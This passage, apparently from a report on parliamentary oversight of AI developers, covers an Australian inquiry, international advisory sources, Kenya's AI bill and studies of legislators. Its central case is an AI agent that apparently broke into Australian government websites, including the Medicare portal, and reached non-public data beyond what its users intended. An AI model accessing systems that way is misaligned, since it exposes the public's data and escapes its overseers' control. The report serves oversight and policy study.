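Several parliaments tested these limits on Facebook. In 2018 Damian Collins and Bob Zimmer, who chaired committees in the British and Canadian parliaments, invited Mark Zuckerberg to appear before an "international grand committee" on disinformation. Members of nine parliaments met in London that November. Zuckerberg did not attend, so they left an empty chair for him and questioned Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president. The Canadian committee formally summoned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the company's second-in-command, to the group's May 2019 meeting in Ottawa. Neither came, and the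 committee voted to summon them again if they ever entered Canada. Acting together had brought the parliaments more publicity but no power to compel anyone in the United States to appear.

Collins did obtain evidence from Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook, when Kramer visited London on business in November 2018. Kramer had internal Facebook documents with him that a Californian court had sealed. The House of Commons sent an officer to his hotel and warned him that he could face a fine or prison, and he handed them over. The committee published about 250 pages the following month. A summons can therefore work when the right person is in the country, but a committee can't rely on such visits.

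A witness's location also affects whether a parliament can act on false evidence and how well it can protect the witness. The Australian parliament can act against someone for contempt if they lie to a committee in Sydney, but if they lie by video from San Francisco, it can do little until they visit. Honest witnesses abroad risk being sued over what they tell a committee, because a foreign court may not recognise parliamentary privilege, which protects witnesses from such lawsuits. A former employee in California who has signed a confidentiality agreement would be safer giving evidence in person in Australia than by video, and should get legal advice before doing either.

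### What leverage remains

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney although no Australian law could have made him do so. On 27 September, the head of a Senate inquiry said it had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Two days later, SBS News reported that OpenAI would send Kwon to the joint committee (*OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) thought Kwon's seniority signalled that the company was serious about repairing relations, but that Altman would have attracted more coverage.

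OpenAI had reasons to care about those relations. It and Anthropic hope to expand in Australia, and their plans include data centres and research laboratories. The public was wary even before it knew about the breach. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians regarded AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

Anthropic also had a strong reason to talk to members of parliament, because it wanted a change in the law that they would vote on. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that the company asked in its submission for targeted exemptions from copyright law, so that it could train models in Australia, and for faster use of frontier models in defence.

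This leverage is weaker when a government wants the investment as much as the company does. Australia's government was keen to attract American AI developers, so members of the governing party may have felt some pressure to be polite. A country with less to offer developers could still ask questions through government contracts. A ministry that buys access to a model can require the supplier to report incidents and to send a technical witness if parliament asks.

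Market size also affects whether a foreign executive agrees to appear. Zuckerberg refused to go to London or Ottawa, but in May 2018 he went to Brussels to meet leaders of the European Parliament, days before strict new EU data protection rules took effect. The leaders wasted much of the opportunity by asking all their questions first and letting him answer at the end, which allowed him to group the questions and pass over the awkward ones. A committee should make each witness answer one question before asking the next.

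The most dependable leverage is a law that ties duties to doing business in the country. On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the government would legislate for a regulator and for safety and security standards covering all frontier companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents rapidly. The regulator could seek significant penalties. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

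If parliament passes the law, a future committee could ask the regulator, an Australian body, for much of the information this committee had to request from companies abroad. This will work only if the law allows the regulator to share that information. Members can ensure this while considering the bill by requiring the regulator to report every notified incident to parliament within a fixed time, with a confidential annex where necessary.

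### What Kwon was asked and what he conceded

The committee met on 6 October in the New South Wales Parliament in Sydney. Kwon began with an apology and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". Briskey called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it told the people affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information, and should have used the right channels so that several parts of government knew. He also agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

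OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed non-public data on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia. Kwon said the company had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public, but was still looking. It was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025 and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. He said OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment, the work of making models do what people intend.

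Kwon told members that OpenAI had added monitoring that would let staff stop a training run if a model used the internet in a forbidden way, and that the company would support a legal duty to report such incidents. This statement of support may be the most useful thing the committee obtained, because OpenAI will find it harder to lobby against a reporting duty in 2027 after endorsing one in parliament. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, also said his company would welcome such a duty, and that it would have notified the government of a breach within days.

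The hearing was easier for Kwon towards the end. Andrew Hastie, one of the opposition members who had proposed the inquiry, asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Inviting a company to promote its product in general terms only gets it to repeat its advertising. Australians deciding whether to host data centres may well want to know what they would gain, so Hastie could have asked for one benefit they would notice within two years and what OpenAI would do to bring it about.

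The companies also disagreed with each other in their submissions, which members could have used in their questioning. Anthropic wrote that capabilities were "moving faster than the technical work needed to keep models under control", and called on governments to impose safety obligations. Google, which also sent witnesses, argued that existing laws already covered AI and that separate Australian rules could isolate the country. A member without technical knowledge can read one company's argument to another and ask which part is wrong, so that the witness has to answer a competitor with equal technical knowledge.

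### Criticism about present harms

Darcie Newland, who works on policy against gender-based violence at the Working with Women Alliance, argued in The Point's *AI Select Committee* that debate about AI safety concentrates on what the technology may become and neglects what people already do with it. Abusers turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images, and others generate synthetic images of child sexual abuse. AI systems also reproduce discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Newland said the committee did not ask about these harms, and she contrasted the welcome for AI companies with the government's much sterner treatment of social media platforms.

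One reply to Newland is that the government was dealing with some of these harms through a proposed duty of care for digital services, which she acknowledges would cover chatbots. The first hearing also came less than two weeks after Albanese revealed a break-in at a government website, so it would have been strange to start with anything else. Her criticism still has merit, because developers of image and language models were present and few committees often get that chance. Members could have sent written questions about abusive images without losing any hearing time.

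The breach also doesn't belong clearly to either side of the argument. It had already happened, but it came from an agent acting outside its operators' intentions, a kind of risk that Newland calls a distraction when people project it into the future. The final report did address some other current problems. For example, the committee heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them, and it recommended earlier consultation at work.

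### Testing the answers

A company's statement to a committee shows what the company is willing to say, but members have to compare it with other evidence to find out whether it is true.

Kwon described the break-in as "not super sophisticated". This was partly an excuse, but it also implied that a fairly simple attack had got past a national health agency's security and that the agency had failed to notice. He then suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. Members could have put both points to Services Australia and asked what its logs recorded. The logs could also help to check OpenAI's statement, based on its own review, that the agent had reached no patient records.

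The explanation for the delay needed to be checked against the dates. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and sent its email on 10 September, 29 days later. If the company spent those weeks establishing facts, it should be able to list what it learned and when, and a committee can ask for that list in writing. In the Australian parliament, witnesses who can't answer at once may take a question "on notice" and reply later, and the committee can publish the reply.

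Orr said Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked", which leaves the question of how thorough the search was. OpenAI had said its own search covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 dedicated AI chips. To compare the two statements, members would need to know how far back Anthropic searched, what share of its agents' runs it covered, and how often its method missed incidents that staff already knew about. A member could also ask what Kwon's percentage for alignment was a year earlier, which activities it includes, and whether the emergency review of old incidents counts towards it.

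The government's correspondence about the breach was the best material for checking the official story, but it arrived too late for the hearing. Senator Fatima Payman had asked for it, and the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released it on 23 November, almost seven weeks after Kwon appeared. The documents show a nine-day delay inside the government as well as a longer delay at OpenAI. They also show that staff worried the company would announce the breach before ministers were ready. If members had received these papers in October, they could have questioned officials and the company about the same messages.

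Many parliaments can demand papers from their own government more easily than from a foreign company. A committee that expects to question a developer about an incident should therefore ask ministers for all their correspondence with that company, with a deadline before the hearing. Some of it may need to be redacted, since details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers.

### The letter to the prime minister

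On 12 October, six days after the developers' hearing, the committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter of more than six pages. The final report would have come too late to influence the decisions the government was making about the breach.

The most unusual recommendation, reported by Xinhua, was that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Bank regulators and nuclear safety agencies in several countries already station inspectors at the firms they supervise. An expert at OpenAI with access to the security team's records could have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach around 12 August, four weeks before the email.

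Inspectors usually work under the law of the country where the company operates, so Australia could not send someone into an office in San Francisco without the company's consent. American export controls might also prevent a foreign official from seeing an unreleased model. Australia could make access a condition of selling or training models there, but a developer might prefer to leave such a small market. Inspection would be more realistic if several countries appointed the experts together. The experts would also need the right to report directly to a government, because they would add little if they had to clear their findings with the company's lawyers first.

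The committee also recommended that developers give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia, and that the protection of government data be reviewed immediately. The rest of the letter covered copyright and AI infrastructure. The committee proposed an ongoing parliamentary inquiry to monitor these issues, which could also review new regulation quickly.

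Within a day, David Pocock, an independent senator, said that the prime minister's office had checked a draft of the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the marked copy, in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock worried that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" rather than providing "genuine parliamentary scrutiny". Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was still working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench, and said the work was "about getting above politics".

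The marked copy is good evidence that the prime minister's office saw the draft, and neither Briskey nor Duniam disputed this in the remarks AAP reported. It is weaker evidence that the office influenced the text, because AAP did not report whether the committee changed anything in response. A senior opposition senator stood behind the text, which also counts in the committee's favour. But advice to a prime minister loses value if his office has already approved it, since readers can't tell which ideas the members dropped to win approval.

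Many parliaments treat the unauthorised release of a draft committee report as a contempt, and a house could prevent such doubts by applying the same rule to letters. Members who want to know whether a recommendation is workable can ask officials in a hearing or in writing, and publish the exchange.

### The final report

The committee produced a final report with more than 40 recommendations in late November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes proposals for a safety regulator, payment for Australians whose work trains AI models, and penalties for companies that break the copyright rules. In Recommendation 44, the committee asks the government to help businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, become more productive with AI. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee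 also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

Readers have to search through all these subjects to find what the inquiry learned about developers. The list is long partly because the inquiry had 14 terms of reference, each of which needed some kind of answer. A committee can reduce this problem by naming its few most important recommendations, with a responsible minister and a date for each.

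The report also repeated the call for a dedicated parliamentary committee on AI, at least the second such recommendation in two years. In March 2025 the committee that oversees public spending published its report on the use of AI in government (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). It had proposed a joint committee on AI and emerging technologies, established by statute, for "effective and continuous" oversight (Parliament of Australia, *List of recommendations*). A statutory committee survives elections, while one created by a resolution of the house normally has to be created again in each new parliament. Canada has had a similar proposal for a standing committee on AI.

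The strongest argument for a permanent committee is that it can investigate incidents whenever they happen. Australia's select committee finished its report at about the time the Medicare correspondence came out, so it could not recall Kwon or call the officials who wrote the emails. Its members had also spent three months learning about the subject, and a permanent committee would keep at least some of them together. The argument against it is that other committees may then neglect AI, even where they know more. A health committee understands hospitals better than an AI committee does, and the two would need to hold some joint hearings.

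### The government's response

A committee still has work to do after its inquiry reports, because it cannot order a government to do anything. It can oblige ministers to explain themselves if there is a deadline for the reply. Australian governments are supposed to answer Senate committees within three months.

A general election in May 2025 explains some, but not most, of the 16-month delay that followed the 2024 inquiry. The committee's first recommendation, in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), was dedicated legislation across the whole economy to regulate high-risk uses of AI. The committee also wanted general-purpose models, such as large language models, listed as high-risk uses. By August 2026 the government had ruled out a single law for the whole economy, according to Webb and colleagues.

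Disagreement within that committee may have made it easier to set the report aside. In their *Dissenting report*, the opposition's members, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed that governing AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted safeguards that did not get in the way of opportunities such as new jobs. The 2026 inquiry had an advantage here because the opposition had proposed it.

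After the government finally responded to the Senate committee's report, Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote to it in reply. *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* complained that the government was ignoring physical dangers from AI and moving far too slowly to keep up with the field. Jay campaigns on the subject and would probably have wanted more from almost any government, but assessing the complaint about speed takes no special knowledge. The committee took its evidence in 2024, and by the time ministers replied, developers had moved on to agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. Eleven weeks after the ministers' reply, an agent broke into the Medicare portal.

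In late 2026 the government moved much faster, but it responded first to its own advisers. It had commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced the new regulator. One recommendation was to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Accepting it committed the government only to considering the requirement, but Albanese promised the same day that notification would be mandatory.

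The joint committee published its final report about two weeks later and noted that the prime minister had already announced a regulator. Its October letter may have helped prompt the announcement, but so may the review, the public anger and the government's plans for legislation, which predated the committee's first meeting. Albanese's list of duties did not include the experts inside companies or the early access for security agencies. Members can raise both when the bill arrives in 2027 and ask the minister to accept or reject each, with reasons. A select committee ends with its report, so they may have to do this individually unless parliament creates the permanent committee first.

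## Borrowing expertise from other parliaments and international bodies

Much of what a small or poor parliament needs to know about advanced AI is the same in every country, including how developers test their models, what has gone wrong with them and how other legislatures have written their laws. Few parliaments could persuade OpenAI to fly an executive in from the United States, as Australia's did in October 2026. But the executive, Jason Kwon, gave his evidence in public, so a committee in Namibia or Laos can use what he conceded without holding its own hearing.

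Other questions can only be answered locally. People abroad are unlikely to know which of a country's hospitals depend on a foreign model, whether its data protection law already covers automated decisions, or what its ministers have learned in confidence. A parliament that borrows expertise still has to find these things out itself, and then decide which risks are acceptable.

### The main channels

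The table compares free sources that any parliament can use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, and STOA is the European Parliament's panel on the future of science and technology.

| Channel | Who writes | How often | Languages | Written for legislators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPTA | Technology assessment offices | A joint report most years, other papers as members finish them | English for joint reports, national languages for many others | Yes |
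| STOA | Research institutes under contract | As the panel commissions studies | Mostly English | Yes, for the European Parliament |
| European Parliament's research service | Parliamentary staff | Continuously | Mostly English, some other EU languages | Yes, for the European Parliament |
| IPU | Its secretariat, and members who draft resolutions | Monthly tracker, other work irregularly | English and French, some Spanish and Arabic | Yes |
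| Westminster Foundation for Democracy | Specialists on parliaments | A brief in 2023, guidelines in 2024 | English, with an invitation to translate the guidelines | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Yearly, with shorter updates | English, with some translations | For policymakers in general |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Yearly | Normally the six UN languages | Mainly for governments |

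EPTA is the best place to look for finished analysis, because its members write for legislators. Its joint reports, like the 2024 one on AI and democracy, are in English, but the French office's long study of AI is in French, which makes it easier to use in Senegal than in Kenya. Translation software helps, though someone who knows the subject should check the technical terms.

STOA's members choose the topics, and outside institutes carry out the studies. A group of institutes began working for the panel in 2005, led by the Karlsruhe institute that also runs the German parliament's office. When a German and a European study reach the same conclusion, it is therefore worth checking whether the same people wrote both. The European Parliament's research service works faster and updates its briefings, but it explains EU law to members who can count on the European Commission to enforce it.

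The International AI Safety Report is the most useful source on the strongest models. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its second edition came out in February 2026. It reviews what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. It is not written specifically for legislators, although some have probably seen it. Its first edition was the only item under AI safety on the reading list for a conference on AI for parliaments that the IPU and others held in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025.

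The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025. The panel's yearly summary of the evidence goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that first took place in Geneva in July 2026. Parliaments had a small part in it through a side event on oversight that the IPU co-hosted. At other events that week, members of parliament asked the international system for stronger technical advice and research support, especially for the Global South, according to IPU (2026). The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's account also describes how hard it is for legislatures to get expertise on AI (CPA, 2026).

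### Using AI and overseeing it

International bodies advise parliaments on the AI tools that members and staff use themselves, for example to transcribe debates, and on the AI that companies build and parliaments have to govern. Both kinds of advice appear under very similar titles, but a committee about to question a frontier developer needs the second kind.

A meeting in The Hague in June 2025 is an example of the first kind. Representatives of 17 parliaments compared their progress with AI, and the IPU's *The road to AI maturity* (2025) reports that they suggested starting with five to ten simple rules. They also described how the Canadian House of Commons teaches staff to use AI tools safely instead of blocking the tools. This advice is sensible, but a parliament could follow all of it without learning what to ask about a model's safety tests.

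The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's best-known work on AI is also about the tools parliaments themselves use. *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024) presents 40 guidelines by 22 specialists from 16 countries. Ten guidelines cover ethics, nine cover privacy and security, and seven cover system design. Three cover artificial general intelligence, which the guidelines treat as improbable.

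The Foundation had covered oversight a year earlier in *A Democratic Approach to Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* (Read, 2023), written for members of parliament, their staff and participants in the first AI safety summit, which the United Kingdom hosted that November. The Foundation's recommendations from the same time include creating specialised parliamentary bodies on AI and building links to sources of expertise (WFD, 2023).

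The IPU produces both kinds of advice. Its member parliaments unanimously adopted *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), a resolution that calls on them to pass laws on AI, train members and staff, and make companies disclose how they use data. It includes nothing on testing models before release. The drafters came from Canada and Tanzania, so neither represented a country that hosts frontier AI developers (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024).

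More than 200 members and staff from 65 countries then agreed to the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). Of its 13 recommendations, eight are about governing AI, two are about parliaments' own tools, and three cover both. The fifth, the most relevant here, is that parliaments find experts at home and abroad who can keep committees and research services informed about AI's harms and risks. None of the 13 explains how to question a developer.

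The declaration also set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for parliaments to report their progress and 1 August for the organisers to publish a status report. That October, the UN Development Programme, one of the organisers, published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note on parliaments' main concerns about AI, their first steps and the support they need.

The IPU addressed the most powerful AI models more directly in 2026. Its web page *Artificial intelligence* lists a new issue brief on how parliaments can address "extreme risks", along with a guide to protecting children's rights. *Extreme risks from AI*, the announcement of a related webinar, lists four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. The IPU offered the webinar in English, French, Spanish and Arabic. Its speakers included Lori Trahan, a member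 of the US House of Representatives, although Congress does not belong to the IPU.

The table sorts these materials by main subject. It adds five sources from the IPU: *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker that covered 68 countries by May 2026; *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a committee motion; the IPU's own guidelines; its *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments*; and its survey of parliaments' digital systems (2024).

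| Material | Main subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| IPU resolution, 2024 | Governing AI | Declaration |
| IPU Kuala Lumpur Declaration, 2025 | Mostly governing AI | Declaration |
| IPU committee motion, 2026 | Mostly governing AI | Declaration |
| IPU tracker | Governing AI | List of examples |
| IPU brief on extreme risks | Governing AI | Practical steps |
| IPU guide on children's rights | Governing AI | Practical steps |
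| Read, 2023 | Governing AI | Policy brief |
| IPU guidelines | Using AI | Practical steps |
| IPU maturity framework | Using AI | Self-assessment |
| IPU case studies | Using AI | List of examples |
| IPU survey, 2024 | Using digital tools | Survey |
| Fitsilis and colleagues, 2024 | Using AI | Practical steps |

Seven of the 12 documents are mainly about governing AI, and five are mainly about using digital tools. Three of the seven are declarations, which set goals for parliaments but don't explain how to meet them. Only the brief on extreme risks is mainly about the dangers of the most capable systems. Overall, the documents give staff more detailed instructions on running a chatbot than on questioning the company that built it.

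The two kinds of advice overlap. Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, estimates that around 80% of its members know AI exists but don't really understand what it is. She told Rey, in *AI Is an Institutional Challenge, Not an ICT Project*, that the parliament responded with a two-day course from Stellenbosch University on what AI can and cannot do, though most of those who came were staff, because members were busy. A member who has watched a chatbot invent a fact will probably be more sceptical of a company's promises, but will still need help to read a safety evaluation.

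*From vision to action* (IPU, 2026) reports that delegates in Kuala Lumpur thought a lack of training and cultural change held parliaments back more than a lack of money did. But IPU's survey of 115 parliaments or chambers found that a country's income best predicted how advanced its parliament's digital systems were. The survey is better evidence than the delegates' impressions, although it measures digital systems and not skill in overseeing AI. Training also costs money, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

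### Kenya's AI bill

Kenya's parliament sent two members and two officials to Kuala Lumpur. Less than three months later, on 19 February 2026, it published a bill to regulate AI. The bill's sponsor, Senator Karen Nyamu, had not been in the delegation.

The delegation's account, the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), contains both kinds of advice. Senator Enoch Wambua, who led the delegation, spoke mainly about tools for parliament, such as summaries of committee reports, better search and automatic subtitles. He also warned that AI was changing faster than parliaments were legislating, and asked for sustained training. The report also notes that data, models and cloud computing are often in different countries, which makes national oversight harder. Participants discussed adapting foreign laws to local conditions.

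It is hard to tell which outside sources shaped the bill. The Senate's 16-page summary, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), lists alignment with international standards as one of the bill's aims but does not name any foreign law, international report or conference. It also does not mention the international network of AI safety institutes, to which Kenya belongs.

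The contents give better clues to the bill's sources. The bill defines AI as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The EU's AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, use almost the same words. The bill also sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, the four levels commonly used to describe the EU's scheme. The drafters therefore probably borrowed from Europe, directly or through another text. The delegation's account dates from the same month as the bill, so it probably came too late to influence the first version.

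The drafters left out the EU law's rules on foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Those rules are the part of the law that matters most for frontier developers. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) calls the lack of any such rules the bill's most significant structural gap. A Kenyan bank that scores loan applicants with a system built on an American model must assess the system's risks and explain its decisions if the system counts as high-risk, but the American company has no duties under the bill. Latif contrasts this with South Korea's law, which places duties on foreign companies whose services Koreans use.

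The delegation had returned with a warning about this problem, in its note on models hosted abroad. If the Senate's committee had compared the delegation's account with the bill, it could have asked which duties fall on the foreign company. The bill can still change, because in August it was still waiting for its second reading, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry on a Kenyan site that tracks parliament.

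Latif's other main objection depended on local knowledge. Kenya's data protection commissioner, communications regulator and central bank already have some authority over AI in their own fields, and the bill would add an AI commissioner without settling who decides when their powers overlap. Latif also doubts that parliamentary allocations and donations, the proposed sources of funding, could pay for the risk assessments, audits and public education that the bill requires. In the Kenyan newspaper article *Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre*, Otiato (2026) raised the related worry that the country might import the regulatory burdens of far more advanced economies.

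Brazil's sources are easier to trace than Kenya's. In 2022 the Senate appointed a committee of jurists, which compared the law in more than 30 OECD countries and did preparatory work for a general AI bill. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and the IPU describes it as inspired by the EU's AI Act. Also in 2024, the lower house's legislative consultancy, its staff of specialist advisers, published a report that used foreign cases to examine how to regulate AI. The lower house then set up a special committee in May 2025, which questioned experts in public hearings. Brazilian members can therefore see what their advisers took from abroad and challenge it, though this does not prove that Brazil's bill is better than Kenya's.

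### Out-of-date summaries and foreign law

International summaries can be out of date when they are first published. The IPU tracker's entry on Canada describes a House of Commons committee that "has been discussing" Bill C-27, which included a proposed AI act. That bill lapsed in January 2025, a month before the IPU first compiled the tracker. The sentence was still there in May 2026, although the IPU had since added news from a Canadian hearing held that February. The IPU updates the tracker every month, but only for some countries each time, so readers should check the date of each entry and then the parliament's own website.

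Scientific reports also go out of date. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report was published four months before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. A committee can still use it to learn how testers measure a model's abilities, but should look for newer evidence on what agents have done.

Even specialists make mistakes about foreign law. Latif wants Kenyans to be able to claim damages when an AI system harms them, and cites the EU's AI Liability Directive as an example. That directive was only a proposal, which the Commission abandoned in 2025. Latif's case for damages does not depend on it, and the EU did revise its product liability rules, which Latif also cites. But opponents could easily have rebutted a senator who quoted the directive in debate.

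Borrowed law may also fail because it relies on institutions or bargaining power that the borrower lacks. If Kenya copied the EU's power to demand documents from frontier developers, a company might ignore the demand or withdraw its service. Kenya might do better to act with its neighbours, or to require its banks and ministries to obtain certain information from suppliers before signing contracts.

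An analyst hired by a parliament to read safety evaluations could also check this material. Before a committee relies on a foreign document, the analyst can write one page on when its evidence ends, whether the laws it mentions are in force, who at home would enforce a similar rule, and which national laws that rule would affect. A parliament that can't afford an analyst could share one with neighbouring parliaments, though each parliament would still need its own lawyer for the last two questions.

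The Kuala Lumpur Declaration proposes pooling staff, and its last recommendation is a shared AI platform that would help members and officials in many countries with scrutiny, policy and drafting, and that each parliament could adapt. The platform could save poor parliaments a great deal of work, but it could also spread a mistake like the one about Bill C-27 to every parliament using it at once. The organisers should therefore let each parliament correct entries about its own laws and show users when somebody last checked them.

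## Checking whether expert advice changes what legislators do

A parliament that hires an analyst, funds an assessment office or borrows another parliament's reports will eventually have to decide whether to continue. Often its evidence is the adviser's own account. In its activity report for 2024 and 2025, for example, the German office TAB explains how its work helps the Bundestag. Such reports are a good record of what staff did, but an office has a strong incentive to overstate its influence. A better check is to look at what members did differently after they got the advice, which depends on how they used it.

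### Three ways of using advice

Suppose an office reports that AI companies often discover incidents long before they tell anyone. A member with no opinion may read the report and decide to support a duty to notify. Another member, who has wanted such a duty for years, may quote it in a speech. Others may never open the report, but after several like it have been published, they may start to think of AI agents as a security problem instead of office software.

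The political scientist Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, calls the first member's use "instrumental" and the second's "substantiating". She adds a "legitimising" use, in which an organisation gains credibility by being seen to consult experts, whatever they say. She developed the scheme for government bureaucracies, using the European Commission's work on immigration as an example, but it suits parliaments too. Officials who use research to improve a decision take a close interest in it but have no particular reason to publicise it, while officials defending a position publicise the findings that help them. Counting how often members cite a report will therefore overstate its use in defending positions and miss some of its most valuable readers, who use it to make better decisions.

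The idea that research slowly changes how people see a problem comes from Carol Weiss, who studied research use in the US government. In 1977 she wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. In *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"*, Conaway thinks this is probably far more common than direct use. Weiss (1979) distinguished seven meanings of "use" in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, but three are enough for a parliament with a small staff.

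| Use | Trace in debates | Trace in amendments | Trace in questions to ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view | A member changes position, or gives a reason they had never given before | The text follows the advice on a point where the party had no policy | The member asks for a fact that the adviser had listed as missing |
| Justifying a view | A member quotes only the helpful findings and keeps the same position | The text matches an older party proposal, now with a report cited in support | The member cites the report and invites the minister to agree |
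| Slow change | Members of several parties use a new term or distinction, usually without a source | Definitions change from one bill to the next | Members ask about a subject that nobody used to raise |

To tell the first row from the second, an analyst needs to know what the member thought beforehand. The easiest way is to save each committee member's speeches and questions on the subject before the advice arrives. Some good advice leaves no public trace, for example when a member drops a badly drafted amendment after talking to an analyst. A committee clerk can keep a confidential note of such cases.

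### Experiments on attention

Legislators who ask for advice probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the advice's effect. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives advice.

In the largest experiment on AI policy, two researchers and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States in late 2021. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email presented AI mainly as a matter of technological competition or of ethics. They recorded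 who clicked on the links, and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Legislators also responded as much to emails about ethics as to emails about competition.

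These are relative increases. For example, if 5% of the control group had engaged, the other emails would have raised engagement to between 6% and 7%. A click also only shows that someone in the office was curious. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma because legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions arguably need the information most.

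The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and legislators may be less open to persuasion now. AI policy in the United States at first appeared bipartisan, but Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* has since examined how parties come to divide over a new issue, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws. A fact sheet will probably have less effect on a member whose party has already taken a position.

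*Does scientific evidence capture the attention of policymakers?* (Rincón García, 2021) reports an experiment on members of the European Parliament, conducted within a real advocacy campaign in April 2018. Messages that announced ideas attracted more attention than messages that offered empirical evidence, whatever the members' political group, gender or support for the policy. An assessment office could therefore put the policy idea in a report's title and the evidence in the text, though a catchy title does not guarantee that anyone will read further.

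### Experiments on positions and policies

Researchers have also tested whether advice changes a legislator's public position. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two US state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The most informative experiment covered 81 of the 99 members of a southern lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. Some members got a face-to-face briefing on four of the bills from a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature. Others got the same information from a staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus.

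The staffer's briefings raised the share of members who co-sponsored a bill by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet support for education funding. This also had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

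That is limited evidence for in-house advisers because the comparison rests on one staffer and one advocate, who may have differed in charm or skill. The staffer also seems to have been one of the researchers. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, about personally briefing some 75 legislators for an earlier trial, and the later paper says its staffer was the person who gave those briefings. The earlier trial found an effect of about 5 points, so the staffer's result is at least repeatable, but nobody knows whether an ordinary caucus employee would match it.

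The results are also a reason for caution about ControlAI's count of supporters in Canada's parliament. The parliamentarians who were briefed were not chosen at random, so some supporters may already have favoured a ban on superintelligence.

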